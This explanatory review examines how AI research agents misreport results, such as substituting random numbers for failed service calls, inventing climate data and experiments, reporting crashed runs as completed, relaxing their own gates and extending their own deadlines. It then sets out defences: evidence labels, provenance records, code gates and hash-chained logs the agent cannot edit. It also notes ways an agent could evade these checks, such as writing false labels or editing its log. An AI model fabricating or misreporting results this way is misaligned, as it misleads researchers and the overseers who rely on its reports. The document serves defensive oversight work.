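|---|---|
| Whether the paper's description matched the code | 52% |
| Whether reported numbers could be traced to recorded outputs | 38% |
| Whether the paper disclosed what the agent had held fixed | 32% |
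| Whether the agent kept to the method stated in advance | 27% |
| Whether claims about what the agent had run were true | 26% |
| Whether the paper reported its baselines honestly | 8% |
| Whether the paper reported results selectively | 5% |
| Whether the agent had hard-coded values | 1% |

Many of the failures were errors of detail. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions with different random seeds where the agent had run nine. A third described a model term that the final simulation never applied. Such errors can matter a great deal, but they are different from inventing an experiment. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced a sample of numbers by hand, most of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but referred to something other than what the paper said.

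### What the percentages count

| Source | Who judged | Unit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench | AI judges, then people | Inspected case | Fabricated or invalidated results | About 80% |
| Woo and colleagues | Two AI analysers | Paper | At least one analyser did not label the paper Real | 10%, 43% and 63%, by pipeline |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two researchers | Paper | Results or settings that disagreed with the files | 5%, 31% and 77%, by agent |
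| Lee and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Paper | At least one failed integrity check | 84% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra (same judgments) | Check | Hard-coded values | 1% |

The 84% is the share of papers with any integrity failure, and the 1% is the failure rate of a single, narrow type of check on the same 135 papers, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The similarity between the 84% and MLR-Bench's 80% is largely a coincidence, because the two studies used different agents, tasks, judges and definitions.

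The number of checks also matters. Each paper in Into the Unknown faced about 17.6 integrity checks on average. If an agent fails each check with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that a paper with k checks fails at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With k = 17.6 checks per paper, an agent that fails only 1% of its checks would fail about 16% of its papers. At the overall failure rate of 20% per check, about 98% of papers would fail. The actual figure was 84%, because the failures clustered in some agents' papers. GPT-6 Astra failed about 2% of its checks and 4 of its 15 papers. The failure rate per paper can therefore be high when the rate per check is low, and a benchmark with more checks will report more failing papers even if the agents behave the same.

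None of these figures measures how often agents pass off simulated results as real. The three-arm project's paper, for example, reports 49% for a rival method that never answered a question. Under the criteria in *Into the Unknown*, that paper should fail for claiming an evaluation that did not happen, which would add it to the 84%. It would probably pass the check for hard-coded values, because the script computed the 49% from random draws. A reader who compared the paper only with the results file would find 49% in both. Woo and colleagues' analysers would have to choose one label for the whole paper, even though two arms used real test items and one used random numbers.

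The broad measures include many papers without simulated results. For example, a paper that reports 400 rounds of training instead of 320 fails in *Into the Unknown* and counts as a disagreement for Zhang and colleagues, even if every result in it is real. The 1% figure misses random fallbacks and undisclosed synthetic datasets, so it is not an upper limit on the practice.

The 55.6% figure mentioned at the start comes closer to measuring how often research agents do this. It comes from a study of agents with insufficient data, so it cannot be applied to projects with adequate data.

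To measure the rate directly, researchers would take a random sample of results from finished papers and trace each one to the run that produced it. They would check whether the procedure named in the paper took place and whether the paper disclosed any substitute. They could then report the share of results that were simulated and undisclosed, and the share of papers that contained at least one such result. Woo and colleagues examined the data but not the disclosure, and the other studies combined substitution with other kinds of misreporting.

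### Newer models

Into the Unknown gives the best evidence about recent models, and it shows large differences between them. Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 all ran in the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Opus 4.8 passed 65.3% of its integrity checks, Opus 5 passed 59.5% and Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%. Opus 5 was no improvement on Opus 4.8, so a buyer cannot assume that a newer model will report its work more accurately.

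Among the OpenAI models, 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 15. Chance could produce that gap (a two-sided Fisher exact test, which treats the papers as independent, gives p ≈ 0.14), but the two models' lead over most of the others is much too large to be due to chance. Bias towards OpenAI models in the GPT-6 Astra judge is also unlikely to explain the whole lead, since a second judge, based on Claude Opus 5.5, also rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest in a sample of 30, although it was more lenient overall.

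Rates from different studies should not be read as a trend. Zhang and colleagues found disagreements in 31% of the papers by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, while every paper by Opus 5 failed in Into the Unknown. The later study used research problems that nobody had solved, and its judge applied many more criteria, so the difference does not mean that Claude models became less honest.

GPT-6 Astra had the best recent result, as none of its 15 papers contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. That sample is too small to show that the problem has gone, since the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. One of the papers also claimed work that the model had not completed. Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine-tenths of its checks, but 5 of its 15 papers contained numbers that contradicted the evidence.

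## Labelling each result when it is produced

Even some of the more reliable recent agents write papers that contradict their own files, so a pipeline needs to record each result's origin without relying on the agent's memory. An evidence label is a structured field, stored with the result, that records how the pipeline produced it.

The best time to write the label is while the step is running. When the rival's service times out in the three-arm project, one program has the error, the fallback and the random outcome, and can save them together. An hour later, only the 98 may be left. Woo and colleagues' analysers added labels afterwards by reading each project's code, and stored every label with the files that supported it. But the rival's script alone would not have told them whether the fallback had run.

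The reasons for decisions are even harder to recover. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that reconstructed microscope sessions from instrument records but could not fully recover why decisions were made. The paper's own X-ray system keeps complete transcripts, but reconstructing its decisions still took two AI raters for each message and three AI verifiers for each link between events.

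### A record for the rival method

The pipeline could store this record with the rival's 98 correct answers:

```json
{
  "quantity": "rival method, correct answers on 200 test items",
  "value": 98,
  "label": "simulated",
  "method": "random draw, probability 0.5 for each item",
  "run_id": "rival-001",
  "code_version": "commit 7c41e0a",
  "data_source": "Python random generator, no seed set",
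  "data_file": "rival_outcomes.csv",
  "data_hash": "sha256:3fa9...",
  "replaces": "200 answers from the rival method's service",
  "reason": "TimeoutError on all 200 calls",
  "set_by": "pipeline wrapper, version 1.2"
}
```

The `quantity` field names the claim to which the label applies. As a count of successful coin tosses, the same 98 would be real.

The next few fields let somebody check the record. `run_id` leads to the logs of one execution, and `code_version` to the exact state of the script. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a changed file will almost certainly have a different hash. The script set no random seed, so nobody can repeat the draw, and the saved file of outcomes is the only evidence of it. The test items do not appear under `data_source` because the 98 does not derive from them. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run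 molecular simulations, has a similar provenance criterion, which requires the input identities, code and result versions, and checksums to all agree and tie the reported result to its source.

A person can use `replaces` and `reason` to decide what to do next. After a time-out, the team can rerun the rival method when the service is back. If the rival's code had never been published, the team would have to drop the row.

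### Choosing the categories

The simplest label is a yes/no flag. DICOM, the standard for medical image files, has had one since March 2024. *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) defines YES as meaning that some or all of a file's content is artificial. It makes this explicit because the rest of the file may not show it. A synthetic scan can list the model name of the scanner it imitates and an X-ray tube voltage, even though no X-rays were used. Similarly, in a research pipeline, the rival's 98 might appear beside the correct model name, prompt and number of items.

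Four labels cover the values a pipeline produces: real, simulated, placeholder and unknown. A yes/no flag is too coarse because the last three need different treatment. A paper may report a simulated value if it discloses the simulation, but it should never report a placeholder. Somebody has to investigate a value of unknown origin before anyone uses it. Woo and colleagues' Fabricated label does not apply at this stage, because nobody has reported anything yet.

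A result with no label should count as "unknown", never as "real". If a missing label counted as real, results from the original fallback code and from every tool that nobody had updated would appear real. DICOM has a precedent in its older flag for phantoms, the test objects that technicians scan in place of patients. If that flag is missing, the subject may or may not be a phantom, according to DICOM's *Common Composite Image IOD Modules*. The description of the synthetic-data flag has no such rule, so a careless reader could assume that every unflagged image is real.

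If few tools in a pipeline set labels, this default will mark most results as unknown, and people will learn to ignore the warning. The label is only useful if the commonly used tools set it automatically.

### Who sets the label

The tool that runs a step should set the label, because the agent that writes the paper sees only what earlier stages passed on and may benefit from a better-looking result. The pipeline can put a wrapper, a small piece of code that runs around another, on the function that calls the rival's service:

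```python
try:
    correct = ask_rival(item)          # wrapper attaches "real"
except TimeoutError:
    correct = random.random() < 0.5    # wrapper attaches "simulated"
```

The wrapper on `ask_rival` attaches the label "real" only when the service returns an answer. A second wrapper, on the random number generator, attaches the label "simulated". If the agent used a generator without a wrapper, the value would have no label and count as unknown.

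The wrapper should enclose only the service call. If it enclosed the whole evaluation function, it would also cover the fallback and label the 98 as the real output of a completed evaluation.

An agent that writes the script can also write a false label into it. Likewise, DICOM's editors do not expect their flag for synthetic images to stop anyone who inserts such images on purpose. Preventing false labels requires controls on what the agent can change.

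### Results calculated from other results

Most numbers in a paper come from calculations on other results, and these also need labels. A simple rule is that a derived result takes the weakest label among its data inputs:

label(result) = weakest of {label(x₁), ..., label(xₙ)},

where x₁ to xₙ are the data inputs. From strongest to weakest, the order is real, unknown, simulated, placeholder. Unknown comes second because a value of unknown origin may still turn out to be real.

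| Derived result | Data inputs | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method minus baseline | 116 and 104 | 6 points | Real |
| New method minus rival | 116 and 98 | 9 points | Simulated |
| Average of the three arms | 104, 116 and 98 | 53% | Simulated |
| Rank of the new method | 104, 116 and 98 | First of three | Simulated |

The rank is easy to overlook. The new method's 58% is real, but its first place depends on the rival's simulated score. A sentence that gives only the 58% and the words "best of the three methods" would still rely on that simulated score without showing it.

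DICOM has a version of this rule, under which content derived from data flagged YES should also be flagged YES.

The rule labels too many results "simulated" if the pipeline applies it to every input. Suppose the baseline script shuffled the test items before the run. The order came from the random number generator, so the wrapper labelled it "simulated". The planner may also have chosen 200 items per arm after a power calculation on simulated experiments. If these inputs counted, the baseline's 104, the new method's 116 and everything calculated from them would be labelled "simulated" too. Nearly every result would then carry the label, making it useless for finding the 98.

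The pipeline therefore has to distinguish data from settings. A setting is a choice about how to carry out the procedure, such as a random seed, the order of the items or the planned number of items. A setting may be a poor choice, but only data can be false, because it represents something that happened or was the case. The number 200 can be either. It is a setting when it is the planned number of items, and how the planner chose it does not affect the label. In an accuracy of 104/200 it is data, because the accuracy would be wrong if the script had run only 180 items.

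Settings still belong in the record, since they can change a real result a great deal. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, give the example of a coating whose thickness their software measures from a map of the surface. The user marks one rectangle on the coating and one on the bare material beside it, and the software calculates the height difference between them. Different placements of the rectangles gave differences from 230 to 770 nanometres on the same sample. All of these values are real, but a reader needs to know where the rectangles were placed to interpret them.

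Before the results exist, somebody should decide which inputs count as data, for instance in the project plan. Otherwise an agent could call the 98 a "default comparison value", file it under settings and still label the nine-point lead as real.

This distinction still leaves some difficult cases. In particle physics, researchers often divide a count of observed events by the fraction of events their detector should catch, which they estimate by simulation. The final measurement is real, because the method calls for the simulation and the paper describes it, so the procedure in the claim did take place. But the fraction is data by the test above, so the rule would label the measurement simulated. The plan could list such inputs as exceptions, and the record would then name them beside the "real" label.

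The rule also ignores how many outcomes are simulated. Suppose the rival's service had failed on 3 of the 200 items and answered 100 of the other 197 correctly. If those 3 were given random outcomes, the whole score would count as simulated, just as it would if all 200 outcomes were random. With a label on each item, the paper could report that the rival's accuracy on all 200 items lies between 50% (100/200) and 51.5% (103/200). It could instead report about 50.8% (100/197) and state that three items are missing, though this would overstate the rival's accuracy if its service tended to time out on the hardest items.

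The rule covers values calculated from other values, but not decisions based on them. If an agent drops a fourth method because it scored below the rival's 98, no remaining number is calculated from the 98, so the labels don't change. Only a record of the decision would show that the 98 influenced it.

### Where to attach the label

| Place | What it is good for | How the label gets lost |
|---|---|---|
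| The value itself | Follows the number through sorting and splitting | A calculation returns plain numbers, or a language model retypes them |
| A table column | Programs can filter on it | A merge keeps only the columns that all tables share |
| The file name | People notice it when they open the folder | Somebody renames the file or copies numbers out of it |
| The figure | Readers see it beside the data | Somebody crops the image or redraws the plot |
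| The sentence | Readers need no other file | An agent shortens the sentence for the abstract |

Penkov and Shen found examples of the weaker arrangements in a materials laboratory's notebook. One sample's record held two analysis files, one of which had a different sample's code in its title. Another record had two screenshots in place of a raw X-ray scan, so nobody could recalculate the result from the data. Language-model agents had kept better records, writing the source file's name into the text for every number they reported. Every number Penkov and Shen spot-checked matched its file, but a program cannot reliably search or test references in free text.

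A pipeline should store the full record with each value and generate the other labels from it. A program can then add "simulated" to the table row, figure legend and file name, and give the writing agent a sentence that already includes the word. These labels are necessary because readers do not see the database. If an agent deletes the word, the stored record still shows that the result was simulated.

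### What existing schemes record

Existing software can record how agents and workflows produce their output. None of the three schemes below has a standard field for whether a result is real or simulated, but a pipeline could use parts of each.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV vocabulary to language-model agents. It adds entries for each tool that an agent runs and each call to a model, with the prompt, the response and details such as the model's name and provider. A programmer places a one-line marker above a tool's code, and the software saves the inputs and outputs every time the tool runs, so the record comes from the execution rather than the agent's own account of it.

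In their example, sensors on a metal 3D printer measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effect of possible settings for the next layer, and an agent based on GPT-4o chooses among them. The scheme puts the sensor readings and the model's predictions in the same class, DomainData. A user can still tell them apart by looking up whether a sensor driver or the physics model generated them. That lookup would not help with the rival's 98 if one marked tool contained both the service call and the fallback, because the record would show a single tool with an ordinary output. DomainData also includes parameters, so the class does not separate data from settings either.

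Souza and colleagues tested the scheme on a workflow that imitates the planned printing system, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They showed that a user could trace an agent's decision back to the first sensor data and forward to later layers. They did not count how many planted errors the records would expose.

RO-Crate packages research files for sharing. The *RO-Crate Metadata Specification 1.2* (Sefton, Ó Carragáin and colleagues, 2025) defines a crate as a set of files with one metadata document that describes them. According to its chapter *Detailing provenance of entities*, the document can list each action that created a file, with the instrument or software, the inputs and the outputs. It can also give an action the status "failed" and store the error message.

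A crate could describe the rival's arm accurately by recording two actions. The first would be the call to the service, with a failed status and the time-out as its error. The second would be the random draw, with Python's generator as its instrument. But the status is optional, and software that monitors only the script as a whole would miss a failure followed by a silent fallback and record one completed action.

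RO-Crate allows extra fields from Schema.org, a general vocabulary for describing things on the web. To record the missing label, a pipeline would do better to define its own field with the four labels than to use Schema.org's *digitalSourceType*, which describes the nature of a work's digital source. That property takes its values from *IPTCDigitalSourceEnumeration*, whose codes are for digital media, and Schema.org still lists the property as new. Other groups' software would not recognise the pipeline's own field without an agreement.

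Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023), in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*, extended the format to whole workflows. They keep the plan separate from the record of what ran, and they offer three levels of detail. The level that covers every step of a planned workflow would show the fallback only if the fallback were a separate step. They also distinguish input files from single values that a user passes, such as a number on the command line. This roughly matches the difference between data and settings, but it can mislead, because a configuration file contains settings and an agent could pass the rival's 0.49, which is data, as a single value.

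This extension has had more practical use than PROV-AGENT. Developers have built it into six workflow systems, and Leo and colleagues used their own tool to re-run an image-analysis workflow from its record. These uses test whether different systems can exchange and repeat runs, but provide no evidence about undisclosed substitutes.

The newest of the three schemes, from Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), was written for autonomous research. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* proposes that pipelines give an identifier to every object an auditor might want to inspect, including datasets, drafts, figures and single claims. Each object has a type, a timestamp, and either a link to its content or a hash of it. Every step that turns one object into another lists the new object's parents and, separately, any other objects consulted. The second list could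 hold the settings, so the rule for derived results would apply only to the parents.

Their proposal treats a claim such as "accuracy improves by 4.2 points" as a separate object. A record called an evidence binding links the claim to a specific value in a specific file, and a checker then adds a verdict such as supported, unsupported or contradicted. Every claim in the final paper must have an evidence binding, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" status.

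This would not be enough for the rival's accuracy. The claim of 49% would match the results file, so the checker would mark it "supported". To prevent this, the results file needs its own label. Yin and colleagues leave the list of kinds open, so a pipeline could add "simulated result", but two laboratories might word it differently.

Yin and colleagues have not tested their proposal. They suggest giving reviewers generated papers with and without the new records and measuring how long the reviewers take to find unsupported claims. They also want the comparison to use the best records that pipelines already keep, since almost any scheme would look good against poor ones. They expect that full adoption won't be feasible in the short term, and suggest that pipelines store full evidence bindings for selected claims and only identifiers and hashes for most files.

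### A laboratory notebook that labels each value

The most detailed evidence on labelling individual numbers comes from Penkov and Shen's notebook, a database in which people and language-model agents record samples, instrument files and measured values. Between March and October 2026, the laboratory's users made 7,710 entries or changes, and agents made 26% of them. Agents typically left one or two seconds between consecutive entries, while the regular human users left between 9 and 23 seconds. A person could not review the agents' entries as fast as they arrived.

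At first the notebook linked each value to a sample but not to a file. To see what problems this had caused, Penkov and Shen traced six studies that people had recorded by hand. They ran the notebook's file-reading software on the attached instrument files and compared its output with the 26 stored values.

| Studies | Values | Matched an attached file | Differed from it | Software extracted no such quantity |
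|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coatings, etching and friction | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| X-ray optics | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 13 | 4 | 9 |

The software did not extract the nine quantities in the last column, so those values may be correct. The four differences are more troubling. One record listed a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, while the software read 8.97 from the stored file. The record could not show whether the file or the software had changed, or whether the person had selected different measurement points.

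Penkov and Shen also traced two studies conducted by agents. These had source references in the text but no measured results in the table of values. The agents had recorded the origins of their numbers well, but in the text, where a program could not use them.

The redesigned notebook labels every value with one of four source kinds. "Reader" means software extracted the value from a file, and the entry stores the file's identifier, the software's name and version, and the name of the extracted quantity. "Derived" means the notebook's server calculated the value from other values with a registered formula. "Manual" means a user entered it directly, and "Unknown" means it has no source. If someone edits a Reader or Derived value, its label changes to Manual.

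Agents cannot submit Derived values that they have calculated themselves. Instead, the server looks up the inputs in the notebook, does the calculation and stores the identifiers of the values it used. For a wear test, it divides the cross-section of the worn track by twice the product of the load and the number of cycles. If any input is Manual or Unknown, the notebook marks the result as not fully recalculable from raw files.

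A drift check re-runs the software on the stored files and reports any value that has changed. Penkov and Shen tried the system on two new studies, one of an X-ray mirror coating and one of a wear-resistant coating. Agents recorded 46 values from 19 files, 45 labelled Reader and one labelled Derived, and the drift check found no changes. This is unsurprising, because the same software was reading the same files shortly afterwards. A harder test used a separate script that did not use the notebook's software. The script reproduced 44 values closely and, using simpler methods, the other two to within about 4% and 10%.

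The trial shows that agents can fill in structured source fields when their instructions require it. But it was small, and the instructions barred agents from typing in raw numbers, so it does not show how they would behave under pressure from failed steps. Penkov and Shen also have not tested the redesign over months of ordinary use. Penkov owns the company that develops the notebook. Penkov and Shen examined the documentation and code of five other research-data platforms and found that none links each stored number to both its file and the version of the software that read it.

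The notebook's "Reader" label shows how a number was obtained from a file but not where the file came from, which is an important gap for simulated results. If an agent generated a synthetic instrument file in the right format and uploaded it, every number from it would be labelled "Reader", and the drift check would pass because the numbers would match the file. To close the gap, the instrument's own software would also need to label the file, and the rule for derived results would carry that label to each number.

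### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures whether labels reduce the number of simulated results that papers present as real. An experiment could give many pipelines the same project, which depends on a service that always times out, and store evidence labels in half of the pipelines. Researchers would then count the papers that report a score for the unavailable method but do not disclose where the score came from. They would also need to run projects where every step works and count the real results that the pipelines label as simulated, because a pipeline that labelled everything as simulated would otherwise get a perfect score.

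## Blocking substitutions and keeping a record the agent cannot rewrite

An evidence label marks the rival's 98 as simulated for later stages, but the script still produces the number and a writing agent can still use it. A pipeline can instead block the substitution and keep a record of the block that the agent cannot edit.

### A failed step returns a failure

The three-arm project's script needs a different response to the time-out:

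```python
try:
    correct = ask_rival(item)
except TimeoutError as error:
    raise StepFailed("rival method: no answer from service") from error
```

The script now stops at the first time-out and writes no accuracy for the rival method to the results file. A less brittle version would retry the call a few times and, if every attempt failed, record the item as missing, with the reason. Retrying is harmless because a late answer still comes from the rival method. But the accuracy calculation must not silently drop missing items. Python's pandas library skips missing values by default when it calculates a mean, so if three of the rival's 200 items were missing, it would return the accuracy on the other 197 without a warning.

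A group of Earth scientists adopted strict rules after seeing how its own agents handled failed steps. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 incidents from four agent systems that the group built between 2023 and 2026. In two of the systems, agents that could not download climate data put random numbers in variables named as if they held model output. In one run, every route to a cloud archive failed, the last at a payment page that no agent could pass without a person. The agent then invented the data, and a person discovered this only by reading the final response.

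In another incident, a system published synthetic climatologies (long-term averages of the climate) and invented lookup tables with high confidence, and cited real datasets as their source. This is worse than an unexplained number because a reader who follows the citation finds a genuine dataset.

The group responded with two rules. The first is a static check, which examines the agent's code without running it. The check stops the run if a variable whose name suggests model output gets its values from a random number generator, as in `temperature = rng.normal(15, 8, 365)`. The second rule bans synthetic fallbacks, so a tool that cannot reach its real source must return an explicit failure, marked as low confidence, that names what is missing. The developers of one system also turned past fabrications into 37 tests that check whether a new version repeats them.

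Kuznetsov and colleagues report that the static check has stopped code in practice, so agents still wrote code that broke the rule after it was introduced. They do not report how often the check stopped code or how many substitutes it missed, and they warn against inferring rates from their list.

A pipeline should also record failures differently from empty results, so that readers can tell whether a search found nothing or never ran. In one of the group's systems, a software change broke the literature search, and the system recorded each crash as "no relevant documents found". It kept answering questions without literature, and the developers later found 28 identical errors in the logs.

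Partial deliveries are harder to notice. One of the group's data tools checked only the start date of a request. If the requested period ended in the future, the tool returned the data that existed and reported success for the whole period. It also stored this incomplete data under the full date range, so later requests received it too. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose a delivery manifest, a file that lists what the agent requested, what the archive delivered and what it dropped. A program could compare the manifest with the project plan before any analysis begins.

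A ban on synthetic data does not stop an agent from substituting one real dataset for another. For one regional study, the group's system selected ten climate models, three of them for their high resolution. In a later session, the agent replaced those three with standard-resolution versions and attributed the results to "the ten selected models". It had footnoted smaller changes but not this one. The project plan could list the replacements an agent may make, and the pipeline could stop if the agent tries to make any other.

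Explicit failures help only if the pipeline can finish without the missing result. If the last gate accepts only a table with three complete arms, the writing agent may fill the gap itself. Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent invented experiments despite a written instruction not to. The table therefore needs to allow an entry such as "not run: service unavailable". Kuznetsov and colleagues similarly require their own systems to allow "unknown" as an answer.

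### Gates for code and results

A pipeline can also check code before it runs. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a gate that rejects code containing hard-coded arrays of results or common scientific errors, and returns an explanation so that the agent can repair the code. Agents are meant to use validated functions by default, and any unsafe alternative requires an explicit override that the pipeline logs.

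To support this approach, they cite Zhou and colleagues, who evaluated language models on seven hydrology tasks. Given the same descriptions of the data, the models solved about 5% of the tasks on the first attempt when they wrote their own code and 82% when they could use only a catalogue of validated tools. The evaluation is small and concerns mistakes in analysis, not invented data, but it suggests that restricting what an agent can do may help much more than informing it.

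YouRA, the pipeline by Woo and colleagues, splits its main hypothesis into three to seven smaller ones and gives each a gate after the run, marked MUST_WORK or SHOULD_WORK. If its detector finds mock data or hard-coded results, the pipeline tries to repair the code a limited number of times before it passes any results on. If a MUST_WORK gate still fails, the pipeline may retry the experiment, redesign the hypothesis or start again with a new research question. If a SHOULD_WORK gate still fails, it can record the limitation and continue.

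Successful repairs do not create entries in YouRA's archive. Woo and colleagues counted 86 escalations in 30 projects, 81 to the research question and 5 to the hypothesis, but these counts do not measure how often the detector found mock data because they leave out repairs. A pipeline should keep the rejected code and its output beside the repaired version so that an auditor can tell whether the agent fixed the data loading or only hid the substitute better.

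Woo and colleagues also removed four parts of YouRA one at a time and had AI judges score the resulting papers from 1 to 10. The average overall score fell by 0.87 to 1.13 points, and the four drops did not differ by a statistically significant amount. None of these versions removed only the detector. One disabled redesigns and fresh starts, which matter after a detection, but it tests how YouRA responds to failures that repair cannot fix.

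The most relevant version removed the independent controller, a separate model (GPT-5.2) that decides whether the project may continue, and left these decisions to the agent doing the research. In the papers written with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judges repeatedly criticised crashed runs reported as completed and gates that the agent had relaxed afterwards. This suggests that an agent should not decide whether its own work has passed, although Woo and colleagues summarise the judges' comments without counting the cases.

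The detector's effect is therefore unknown, so YouRA's high share of papers based on real data cannot be credited to it. A direct test would run YouRA with and without the detector on tasks where some steps always fail, and count the substitutes that reach the papers.

### False alarms and missed substitutes

A gate that rejected every random number would block ordinary research, which uses them to shuffle test items, set a neural network's starting weights and resample data to estimate uncertainty. A better gate would trace each random value through the code and accept it as a setting, but not as data in a results field unless the plan described that result as simulated. The Earth scientists' check relies on the variable's name instead, so it might miss a random array with an uninformative name like `x`.

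Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if substitutes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scripts contain a hidden substitute, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the other scripts. It raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 16% are correct. The detector would still be useful for choosing which 116 scripts a person should read. But if every alarm stopped a run, the pipeline would lose 98 runs that had no substitute to catch 18 that did. These rates are invented, and Woo and colleagues do not report a false-alarm or miss rate for their detector.

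The pipeline should stop a script automatically only for patterns that have almost no legitimate use, such as random numbers in a variable named after a measured quantity. Broader patterns can go to a reviewer. Any exception a script needs should come from the project plan or a person, because an agent that can approve its own exceptions can bypass the block.

Many substitutes contain neither random numbers nor typed-in results.

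| Substitute | Why a search for mock data may miss it | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Random outcomes saved to a file that a second script loads | The second script reads an ordinary file | A record of which step created the file |
| A smooth curve drawn in place of a failed simulation | The values come from a formula | A test of whether the curve changes with the simulation's output |
| A subset of the supplied dataset | The data are real | Comparing the data's hash with the one in the plan |
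| A standard-resolution climate model in place of a detailed one | The data are real | Comparing the model's identifier with the plan |
| A number that the writing agent invents | No code produced it | Tracing the number to a run |

To test for silent fallbacks without searching for patterns, a pipeline can block the connection to the rival's service and run the script before the real run. A sound script would report a failure, but the three-arm project's original script would return an accuracy near 50%, revealing its fallback. The pipeline can also change the input data and check whether the results change, since hard-coded results would stay the same. These tests miss fallbacks triggered by other conditions, such as a job running for more than an hour.

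### Records from outside the agent

The pipeline has to record what its gates and tests found, and the reliability of that record depends on who writes it. YouRA's central state file logs the time and author of every change, but all the agents in the pipeline can write to it. An agent that is mistaken about its own work can therefore enter the mistake in the file.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, found a minor example. An agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own research questions, carried out five projects and kept the records. In three of the projects, after the software shortened its conversation history, the agent mistook an old message telling it to resume work for a new one. It then extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. In one case it noticed the extra entry and withdrew it. Fujimura took the published times from the records of a separate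 management agent.

Provenance recorded by software outside the agent is stronger evidence than the agent's own log because its errors have a different source. If an agent loses track of having used a fallback, it will probably omit the fallback from both its log and its paper, so the two will agree. A program that records network traffic does not depend on the agent's memory or share its bias towards a good result. For the rival method, it would record 200 requests and no answers. If the results file then gave an accuracy for the rival, another program could detect the conflict.

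### Hash chains

Someone with access to a log can still change it later. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its hash, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀. A change to any entry changes its own hash and every hash after it.

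SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, but a toy rule shows the principle. Let each entry be a number, start with h₀ = 0, and use

hᵢ = (17 × hᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 1000,

where "mod 1000" means keeping only the last three digits. Suppose the log for the rival method has three entries, and somebody later changes the number of time-outs from 200 to 0.

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
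|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time-outs | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 2. Right answers recorded | 98 | 498 | 98 |
| 3. Arms in the table | 3 | 469 | 669 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 669 instead of 469, although nobody changed the third entry. The toy rule is easy to defeat, since changing the second entry to 498 as well would bring the last hash back to 469. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a match with SHA-256.

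A hash chain is not enough if the agent can edit the whole file. It could change the first entry and recalculate all three hashes, leaving a consistent log whose final hash is 669 instead of 469. Only somebody who had kept the original hash elsewhere would notice. The pipeline therefore has to regularly send the latest hash somewhere the agent cannot change it, such as a server under another account. The agent can still make undetected changes to entries written after the last hash was sent.

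Git, the standard version-control system for code, links its saved versions in this way. *Lindsey Provenance Discipline*, a self-published set of practices with a Python package, applies the idea to the phases of a project. Each phase ends with a list of file hashes that includes the hash of the previous phase's list. If a file has changed in the meantime, the next phase cannot close.

### An observed log and its limits

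*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source research assistant that keeps two records. Its agent, Kady, writes a notebook of hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application separately logs every action the agent takes, and the agent has no tool for writing to that log. An auditor can therefore check the notebook against the log.

Each line of the log gives the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files that the action read or wrote, with a SHA-256 hash for each file. The links between actions and files have one of three labels:

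- **Observed:** the tool named the file, or the application found the change by comparing the working folder before and after a command.
- **Inferred:** the application found a change, but a neighbouring action could have caused it.
- **Declared:** the model asserted the link and nothing else supports it.

A link labelled "declared" always keeps that label. In the notebook, a correction is a new entry, and the old one stays visible but struck through. If the agent cites a figure and later regenerates it, the application marks the citation as out of date.

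The paper's title describes the notebook as hash-chained. The system description covers entries that nobody can erase and hashes of individual files, but does not explain how each entry incorporates the previous entry's hash.

Brueckner and colleagues list many limits. The log does not record software versions or random seeds, so it may not contain enough information to repeat a run. It also does not cover computation on remote machines. The application reconstructs the work of sub-agents from their own records and misses any sub-agent that another sub-agent started. It also misses a changed file if its size and modification time stay the same.

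The log does not show what a command did internally, which is its most serious limit for silent fallbacks. If Kady ran the three-arm project's original script, the log would show one command with an "observed" link to the results file and no sign of the fallback. The network record or the wrapper around the rival's service would still be needed.

The agent could also edit the log with an ordinary command, even though it has no tool for that purpose, unless the application has a safeguard that the paper does not describe. The agent runs commands with the researcher's own permissions, and the log is a plain-text file in the project folder. A laboratory can prevent such edits by running the agent under a separate user account that cannot write to the log.

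Brueckner and colleagues compared their assistant with two commercial platforms on 20 research prompts. The assistant's output folders contained a record of the software environment in all 20 cases, while the other platforms never supplied one. However, the agent wrote those records itself, and the comparison did not test the observed log, so it provides no evidence that the log exposes substitutes. All the researchers work for the company that develops the assistant.

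### Plans committed in advance

A record of what happened is more useful alongside a record of what the agent planned to do. In Fujimura's projects, the agent had to commit its plans to Git before running the experiments. It also kept a timeline, a list of claims with their evidence, and hashes of its files. Its instructions allowed it to add to these records but not to change earlier entries. A reviewer based on Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a different company than the agent's, then reran each study and checked that the plans came before the results.

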